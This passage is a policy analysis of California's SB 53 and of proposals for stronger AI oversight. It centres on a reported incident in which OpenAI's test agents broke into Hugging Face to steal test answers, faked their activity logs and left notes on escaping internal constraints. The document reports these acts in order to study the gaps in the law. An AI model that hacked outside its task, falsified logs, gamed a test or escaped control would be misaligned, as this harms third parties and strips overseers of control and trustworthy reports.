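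### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

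These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that a "high" cybersecurity rating was enough to make them compulsory. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

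OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy in the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for it, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

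OpenAI is in a weak position to rely on the ambiguity, since it wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. But under the law, it could easily have avoided the problem by amending the framework to say that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and justifying the change. It would then have had to meet only the amended version. A ruling for the Midas Project might therefore lead developers to write their frameworks more carefully without adding any safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

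The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of 10 February 2026, there was no official finding either way. SB 53 had still made some difference, because the Midas Project could allege a breach of the law and not just a broken promise, and OpenAI had to defend its compliance in public.

### What caused developers to act?

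Most of the evidence so far is about documents. In some cases, developers have also added safeguards, limited access to a model or held back a release. The table gives the most likely cause of each main change.

| Change | Document or decision? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, May 2025 | Decision | Its voluntary policy |
| Anthropic and xAI publish new frameworks, December 2025 | Document | SB 53 |
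| Microsoft promises less frequent reviews, February 2026 | Document | New legal duties |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Document | Expected competition and the cost of stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos, April 2026 | Decision | The model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic completes an automated red-teaming system, October 2026 | Decision | Its voluntary roadmap |
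| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | Decision | Unclear |

The safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are the best evidence that a safety framework can change a developer's decisions. Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic could not be certain that its models had crossed the threshold, but it introduced the protections as a precaution.

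This work can't be credited to a binding law, because Anthropic acted before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and before California passed SB 53. Anthropic says its policy caused the work, but it has an interest in saying so. It might have built some protection anyway to avoid a scandal if its chatbot helped a terrorist. Still, the policy set the standard in advance and made meeting it a condition of release, so it probably affected at least how soon the safeguards arrived and how strong they were. Anthropic also reports that the cost was reasonable. This fits what happened at American factories that had to plan how to pollute less, which made the cheaper improvements and then slowed down.

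The policy may also have influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some developers have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging this, but the other companies faced the same risks and public pressure, so they might have done some of it without Anthropic's example.

A non-binding goal can still lead a company to do safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the target of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early. This is good evidence of effort but weaker evidence of success, because Anthropic chose the goal, ran the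 comparison and judged the result itself.

Anthropic's policy has also let outsiders see some decisions that were previously hidden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before the company uses a new model internally. For internal use, SB 53 requires only confidential summaries. Williams and Freund noted that no other frontier company published its reasoning about such decisions in a structured way. Most of the evidence about decisions therefore comes from one company that discloses an unusual amount, and other developers may have delayed models or added safeguards without saying why.

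Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos are harder to attribute to a threshold in its voluntary policy. The main concern was hacking, and version 3.0 of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations two months earlier. The compliance framework may have played a part, since SB 53 requires developers to deal with the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. But the model's abilities are a simpler explanation, because Anthropic would have faced serious trouble if criminals had used Mythos to break into thousands of systems. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 followed an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face.

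At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. Developers earn money by releasing models, so the pause was a kind of sacrifice that none of the older due diligence laws had clearly produced.

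Anthropic's safety framework may have contributed to the decision. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing that month. One part that could lead to a pause is the promise to delay development when Anthropic has a clear lead. But the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, and the company faced public criticism for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Any of these, or sincere alarm about what its newest models could do, could have influenced the decision.

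SB 53 is a less likely cause. It does not require developers to hold back a dangerous model, so it could have required the pause only if Anthropic's own compliance framework did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the pause, has a section on "voluntary actions" by Anthropic, which also suggests that the company did not think the pause was legally required.

The pause is narrower than the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, which covered training as well as release. But Anthropic never paused releases while it was publicly committed to pausing if necessary, and it did pause them nine months after dropping that commitment, so a written promise was evidently not necessary for the decision. A binding promise could add some assurance that the pause will last if a competitor releases a better model, but neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's current policy provides much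 of that assurance.

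## What did the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in show?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their test. SB 53 had been in force for six months and OpenAI had a published safety framework, so the break-in is the best chance so far to see what the law and the framework do when something goes wrong.

### From the break-in to Newsom's order

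OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. According to KQED, it had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company's servers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

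The damage was limited. The agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's database and gained write access to a few of its code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it shipped, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, called the FBI, and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. Saunders, citing Reuters in *AIPolitics 25*, dates the first conversation between Hugging Face and OpenAI to around 20 July. By then the evidence had been in OpenAI's logs for more than a week. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but Reuters' sources said the company connected its agents to the hack only after Hugging Face's announcement. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI's staff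 noticed the activity but did not realise what it was.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. Unlike a driverless taxi company in California, an AI developer does not need a permit that officials could suspend.

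On 10 August, the Governor of California (2026) responded to the break-in by announcing a programme to protect state systems and critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. At a legislative hearing the same day, a state official said that the break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

On 18 September Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists four changes for them to consider: placing independent verifiers inside AI labs, having outsiders check developers' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and adding loss of control to the incidents developers must report. The order did not itself change developers' obligations, and the recommendations that followed in November are not yet law.

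### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The table compares the break-in with the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, using the text of the law as reproduced by AGORA.

| Reportable incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No, because nobody got hurt |
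| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody got hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful |

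The break-in resembled a catastrophe as the statute defines it, except in scale, since OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added the words "death or bodily injury" in late amendments. Without that condition, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in.

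Only the rule on deception is open to argument. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks the break-in may have met parts of it but doubts that it met them all. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had deceived OpenAI by faking parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking rather than deception of its own staff, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute contains no standard for judging this. This uncertainty makes the state's position less secure than it sounded, as does the timing of Snow's answer, which he gave before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August.

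A report under SB 53 would have added little in this case, because OpenAI's public statement contained far more than the few basic facts the law requires. The gap in the reporting requirement matters more when a company discloses nothing. Mission Local notes that in September Reuters tied OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 had not required a report of that incident either.

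SB 53 already requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but it leaves most near misses out of the reporting duty. The omission is odd because, as *Trust but Verify* explains, the law was meant to generate evidence for future policy. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair answer for an ordinary hack, but much less so when a developer loses control of its own models.

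### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener wrote the bill and was running for Congress, so he had an interest in saying so, but the text of the bill's reporting requirements largely supports him.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. An incident could qualify if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if technical controls failed critically. Both happened at OpenAI. The bill also required that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, though nobody had to be hurt. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company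 with stolen credentials probably did increase that risk while they were loose, but OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed a danger without increasing it.

The 72-hour deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in about a day after it first spoke to Hugging Face. The deadline might have mattered earlier, since OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The attorneys general also cite press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. If OpenAI had reported such signs, officials could have asked about its test environment before the break-in. But the bill would have required OpenAI to report only those signs that met its test of increased risk.

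The claim that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in is weaker. The bill banned developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". The duty to assess a model and add safeguards before using it had the same exemption. ExploitGym was an evaluation, and although a lawyer could argue that running it in an insecure environment was not reasonable, a court would have settled that only after the break-in.

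Some of the bill's duties applied before training began, so they would have covered internal tests too. They required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, make senior staff responsible for compliance, write safety protocols precise enough for an outsider to check, and be able to shut their models down. But developers can only use a shutdown to stop an attack if they know their models are involved, and Hugging Face had stopped this one before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

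Outside audits might have helped more, because an auditor would have examined the developer's internal controls. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start working on mandatory audits. But the bill would have required annual audits only from January 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed its first one by July.

SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53, whose maximum is $1 million. For a first violation that harmed property, involved theft or threatened public safety, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Because the bill covered mainly models that cost over $100 million to train, that maximum would usually have been at least $10 million, and it would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The Attorney General would still have had to prove a violation, and the exemption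 for evaluations would have made that harder.

SB 1047 would therefore probably have made the break-in reportable and might have brought earlier warnings to light, but it would have been unlikely to stop the agents. Newsom has since moved towards the bill he vetoed. In September he asked agencies to examine some of the measures it contained (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026).

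### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first tightened the controls on its research systems, "at the cost of research velocity", while it fixed the flaws its models had exploited. By 28 July it had also deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

OpenAI went further in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made its request to California. Smaller runs continued, and the pause did not affect research in general or products for customers.

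OpenAI also announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said that its new safeguards used a meaningful amount of computing power and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much computing power the safeguards used or how much they delayed research.

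In its later technical report, OpenAI said it planned tighter network access, regular automated security tests, better alerts and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It also concluded that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have recognised the break-in as unsafe. OpenAI had left them off because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking. But it could presumably have kept a monitor that alerted staff without blocking anything, a useful precaution it already knew how to take.

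The amendments OpenAI requested would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording describes the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would be less likely to cover an agent that left escape instructions inside OpenAI's own systems, one of the earlier warnings.

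OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and it had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden smaller rivals. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, cited by The Next Web, noted that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Klonick (2026) argues more broadly in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. These are good reasons to examine OpenAI's proposals closely, but Hugging Face detected and reported the break-in independently, so hype can't account for the break-in itself.

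### The incident, the framework and the law

The case can be read as evidence that developers respond more to harm than to paperwork. The timing supports this reading, since OpenAI presented its July controls as a response to the break-in, the training pause followed within weeks, and SB 53 required neither. Some AI security experts had made a similar prediction about policymakers, telling Fortune (2026) that it would take a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", to make them act.

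However, the harm was small, and publicity may have mattered more. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, and Calvin says the company seems to have "continued business as usual". The known pauses came only after Hugging Face had gone public, and they coincided with the attorneys general's letter and demands from members of Congress for records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI may have made earlier changes privately. OpenAI also said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, so its severity could explain the stronger response.

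SB 53's reporting duty was too narrow, since a law on catastrophic AI risk ought to cover a developer losing control of models that then attack another company. But widening it would not by itself have put the same pressure on OpenAI, because the state would not have had to publish OpenAI's report and the Act does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to stop a test. The Office may pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature or other agencies. Officials would have learned more, but OpenAI might have faced less embarrassment than it did.

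The third possibility is that OpenAI could respond quickly because it already had a safety framework. The pause on Astra is the best evidence for this. OpenAI had already defined a critical level of hacking ability and set up safety committees to review the evidence, so it did not have to invent a standard during the crisis. But after the break-in, it would have been hard to call an even stronger model safe, whatever the framework required.

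The same framework was in place when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, and it did not ensure adequate monitoring. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had relied on indirect tests to rule out long-range autonomy. Five months later, its agents ran a hacking campaign for several days without human direction. Those agents used different models, so OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex. But a framework offers little protection if the developer can't measure the ability that is supposed to trigger its safeguards.

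The incident and the publicity around it were probably the main reasons for the July controls and the training pause, and the framework contributed to the Astra pause. SB 53 probably contributed least. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which might have made the Astra pause harder to avoid, but a $1 million penalty is unlikely to have been decisive. The law may have sped up the political response, since OpenAI, legislators and Newsom could all propose changes to an existing statute. Newsom signed his order 59 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

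These conclusions rest on one case, and OpenAI supplied much of the evidence. METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to assess its safeguards or how well it handled the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had safety frameworks, so their break-ins can't show how a developer without one would have reacted. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, because it had the skill to catch the agents and was willing to publicise the attack. No one outside the companies knows how many similar escapes ordinary precautions have prevented. A better test of OpenAI's framework would be whether the company pauses work on a dangerous model when no incident is in the news.

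## What would make due diligence duties stronger, and at what cost?

SB 53 lets AI developers set their own safety rules, and no public body yet has the power to inspect whether developers follow them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting the law into practice, treats this design as unfinished. The idea of trusting developers but verifying their claims comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

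Singer and colleagues list several choices that California still has to make. One is which companies to cover, since a wider law produces more evidence but burdens firms that pose little risk. Another is how detailed a safety framework must be. A detailed framework is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date faster and contains more promises that the developer might break. The state must also decide which incident reports to follow up first, and that will get harder if legislators extend the reporting duty to near misses.

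Reformers have proposed six main remedies. The least intrusive is a full list of changes to each framework, and the most intrusive is a government power to stop a training run.

### Listing every change to a framework

*Silent Revision* shows that a developer can weaken a promise without clearly telling anyone. The remedy is to require the developer to publish a table with each revision, giving the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change, and to keep earlier versions online. If the table has to include every edit, the developer can't leave one out by deciding it is immaterial.

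Listing material changes would cost developers very little. Anthropic's largest revision had 86 of them. If a lawyer charging $500 an hour spent two hours on each, the bill would be $86,000. The benefit would also be modest, because a list lets outsiders see that a developer has dropped a promise but doesn't restore it. Some developers might respond by making fewer promises.

### Disclosure about models used inside the company

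SB 53 specifies little of what developers must tell the state about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions to fill the gap. The questions cover how long models work without human direction, who has access to them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to fool the company's monitors. Developers would also report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

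The answers could help competitors and attackers. A company that learned its rival had shifted much of its computing power to internal research might speed up its own research. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the details to regulators and auditors in confidence. They concede that this can't remove the risk of embarrassment, which is probably what developers would mind most.

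The proposal defines internal deployment as using a model for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was itself being evaluated, so a developer could argue that the questions did not apply to it. A legal duty should also cover models under evaluation.

### Outside audits

Without an outside audit, only the developer knows whether its account is true. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only of procedures. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to go further and require independent evaluations of the models and of how companies develop them. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The White House task force on advanced AI is also pressing frontier developers directly, giving them until 31 December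 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

There is good evidence that outside testers find flaws in developers' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unreleased versions of their safeguards, and the testers found ways around them that the companies then fixed. But these were voluntary arrangements with public bodies. An auditor that depends on the developer for income has less reason to report bad news.

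An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues in 2013, shows how much auditors' independence matters. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some plants got an auditor at random, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it lets developers choose their auditors, who will still want to be hired again the next year.

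A government could avoid the problem by auditing the labs itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier labs.

### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. After the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence was in OpenAI's logs for more than a week before the company connected its agents to the attack. An evaluator working on site with access to those logs might have made the connection sooner. Bank supervisors already station examiners inside large banks, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon keeps staff in its contractors' factories.

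Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. The best sign of what they might achieve comes from David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. Senator Adam Schiff wants a law requiring every company to accept independent monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

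Banking also shows the limits of supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who can only write reports would have the same trouble getting AI developers to fix the problems they find.

Embedded evaluators also increase the risk of leaks, and may come to share the views of the companies that host them. Few people are qualified for the work, and the companies want to hire them too. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

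### Liability for what models do

When an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, it may be unclear whom the victim can sue. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim against OpenAI for its costs.

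A clear rule about who is responsible would help where that question is the main obstacle to a lawsuit. Like better records, it could make a successful suit likely enough that precautions are worth their cost, but it would not address harm too large for the developer to pay for. It would also be unlikely to cover a scammer who used a model exactly as planned, because the scammer intended that action.

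The drawbacks of stronger duties depend on details that legislators often leave vague. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of its subject to define, and notes that the blueprint it reviewed stated liability only as a principle. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't supervise what the model does afterwards, so strict liability might stop some companies from publishing weights. Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies in September, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, and a House Democrat has since drafted a bill to make developers easier to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

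### Power to block a release or a training run

No current law on frontier AI requires official approval before a release. A power to block models would change that, and it is the only one of the six remedies that could stop a developer that knows its model is dangerous and wants to release it anyway. The California DMV already has a similar power over driverless taxis, which it used against Cruise.

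The main cost is delay. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a quarter. Each day of delay would cost the company about $11 million, and a four-week review would cost about $300 million if it began only when the model was otherwise ready. To justify that, the review would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by three percentage points. For a $1 trillion harm, such as a pandemic, a cut of 0.03 percentage points would be enough. Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the cost to society, since some customers would buy from a competitor and others would go without a model worth more to them than its price. The review would cost much less if it ran while the developer was still doing its own tests.

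A power over releases alone would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the more capable of the two models was an unreleased prototype. It might also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. These are reasons to extend the power to training and internal use, but stopping a training run means judging a model before it is finished.

The power also does little if the regulator lacks the capacity to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. A House draft from June would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If CAISI spent all of that on overseeing five frontier labs, it could pay for 40 specialists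 per lab at $500,000 each. Finding 200 such people who would choose to work for the government is therefore a bigger obstacle than money.

### The federal proposals

Three federal proposals were pending in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Dario Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

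The table draws on Hashim and colleagues for the bills and on Amodei and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, for the outline. A dash means the remedy does not appear in these accounts, though it may appear in the full text.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models used internally | — | — | Tests before internal use | Risk assessment when training or internal use begins |
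| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government | Government or licensed third parties |
| Evaluators inside companies | — | — | Yes, from the government | Yes, with access like an employee's |
| Liability | — | — | For unintended actions against third parties | Complying with the rules would not protect developers from lawsuits |
| Blocking a release | Yes | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Yes | Yes |
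| Limits on training | — | — | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into development | Government could stop a training run |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force in most areas |

None of these accounts mentions a duty to list every change to a safety framework, although it is the cheapest of the six remedies.

All three current bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which is more agreement than Congress had a few months earlier. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, and the September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws. The current bills differ most on who decides what is safe. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would require models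 to meet standards set by the government.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and on these remedies it clearly is. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

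Amodei's outline goes furthest on training. Parekh says two of its principles together come close to "a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run without showing that harm was imminent. The outline would also make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

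### Small firms and "regulatory capture"

Compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A $5 million audit would equal 1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.0125% for one that brings in $40 billion. The usual answer is to exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July varied its duties by developer size, and one of its sponsors said it covered only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

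Exemptions remove most of the burden on small developers, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue could train a frontier model and avoid most of SB 53's requirements. For the most serious risks, it makes more sense to base the duty on what the model can do and have the government pay for small developers' audits.

Some duties are difficult for developers of open models to meet, however much they spend. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics of SB 1047's shutdown requirement called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They are right that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. A law can require a developer to be able to shut down the copies it controls, but the only effective check on published weights comes before publication.

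David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a broader accusation, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term means that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

The best evidence for Sacks's charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state AI laws. The government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Labs could have paid their own evaluators. Hashim (2026)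 argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now.

The November outline is harder to explain as capture. It would let an agency stop Anthropic's training runs, keep the company open to lawsuits and leave most stronger state laws in place. Anthropic might still gain if it found the rules easier to meet than its rivals did, though the rules could be good even then. It may also again support something weaker when legislators negotiate the details. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by letting officials, rather than developers, write the standards and choose the auditors, which is roughly what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for.

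### Regulators who know less, and rules that age

Regulators will know less than developers about how a particular model works. This is a strong objection to letting officials choose the safeguards, and it is why California left that choice to companies. It is a weaker objection to letting officials block a model, because the law can make the developer prove that the model is safe enough, leaving officials to judge the evidence. That still takes expertise, so a regulator that can't hire good staff will tend either to approve everything or to refuse whatever it doesn't understand.

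Rules about AI also become outdated quickly. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones, and a rule with an 18-month delay may be obsolete before it applies. Legislators can let an agency update the details, but the agency could also weaken them, and a hostile administration could set very low standards without asking Congress. This is a good reason to let states keep stronger laws, even though companies dislike having several sets of rules.

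### Rules triggered by evidence

Legislators can adopt a strict duty in advance that applies only once evidence of danger appears, which is a compromise between acting now and waiting for proof. For example, a law could require any developer whose model can break into a well-defended network without help to bring in outside evaluators and get approval before release. Developers of weaker models would only file reports. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to agree on such a blueprint in advance, and Anthropic's first safety policy worked similarly.

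*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* bases its capability thresholds on the rules for nuclear sites and disease laboratories, where the required safeguards depend on the hazard level. Government agencies would publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months, after testing them against real incidents. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power. Parekh explains that a limit on computing power only slows a developer down, while a capability threshold rewards it for making its models safer.

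To see the attraction, suppose half of new models are dangerous enough for the $50 million precautions to produce a net gain of $30 million, and the other half are harmless, so the whole $50 million is wasted on them. Suppose also that developers would not take the precautions on their own.

| Rule | Average gain per model |
|---|---|
| No precautions | $0 |
| Precautions for every model | –$10 million |
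| Precautions only after a perfect test finds danger | $15 million |
| The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones | $7 million |
| The test catches 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones | $1 million |

Even an imperfect test works better than both simpler rules here, but most of the gain disappears if the test misses too many dangerous models. If the harm were permanent and much larger, precautions for every model would work best.

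### Where triggers fail

AI tests often predict real use poorly. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, or a developer may not try hard enough to bring out what it can do. Success in a test is therefore more reliable evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools or more attempts. Tests can also stop being informative as models improve. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may soon get nearly everything right on two standard tests of AI research skills.

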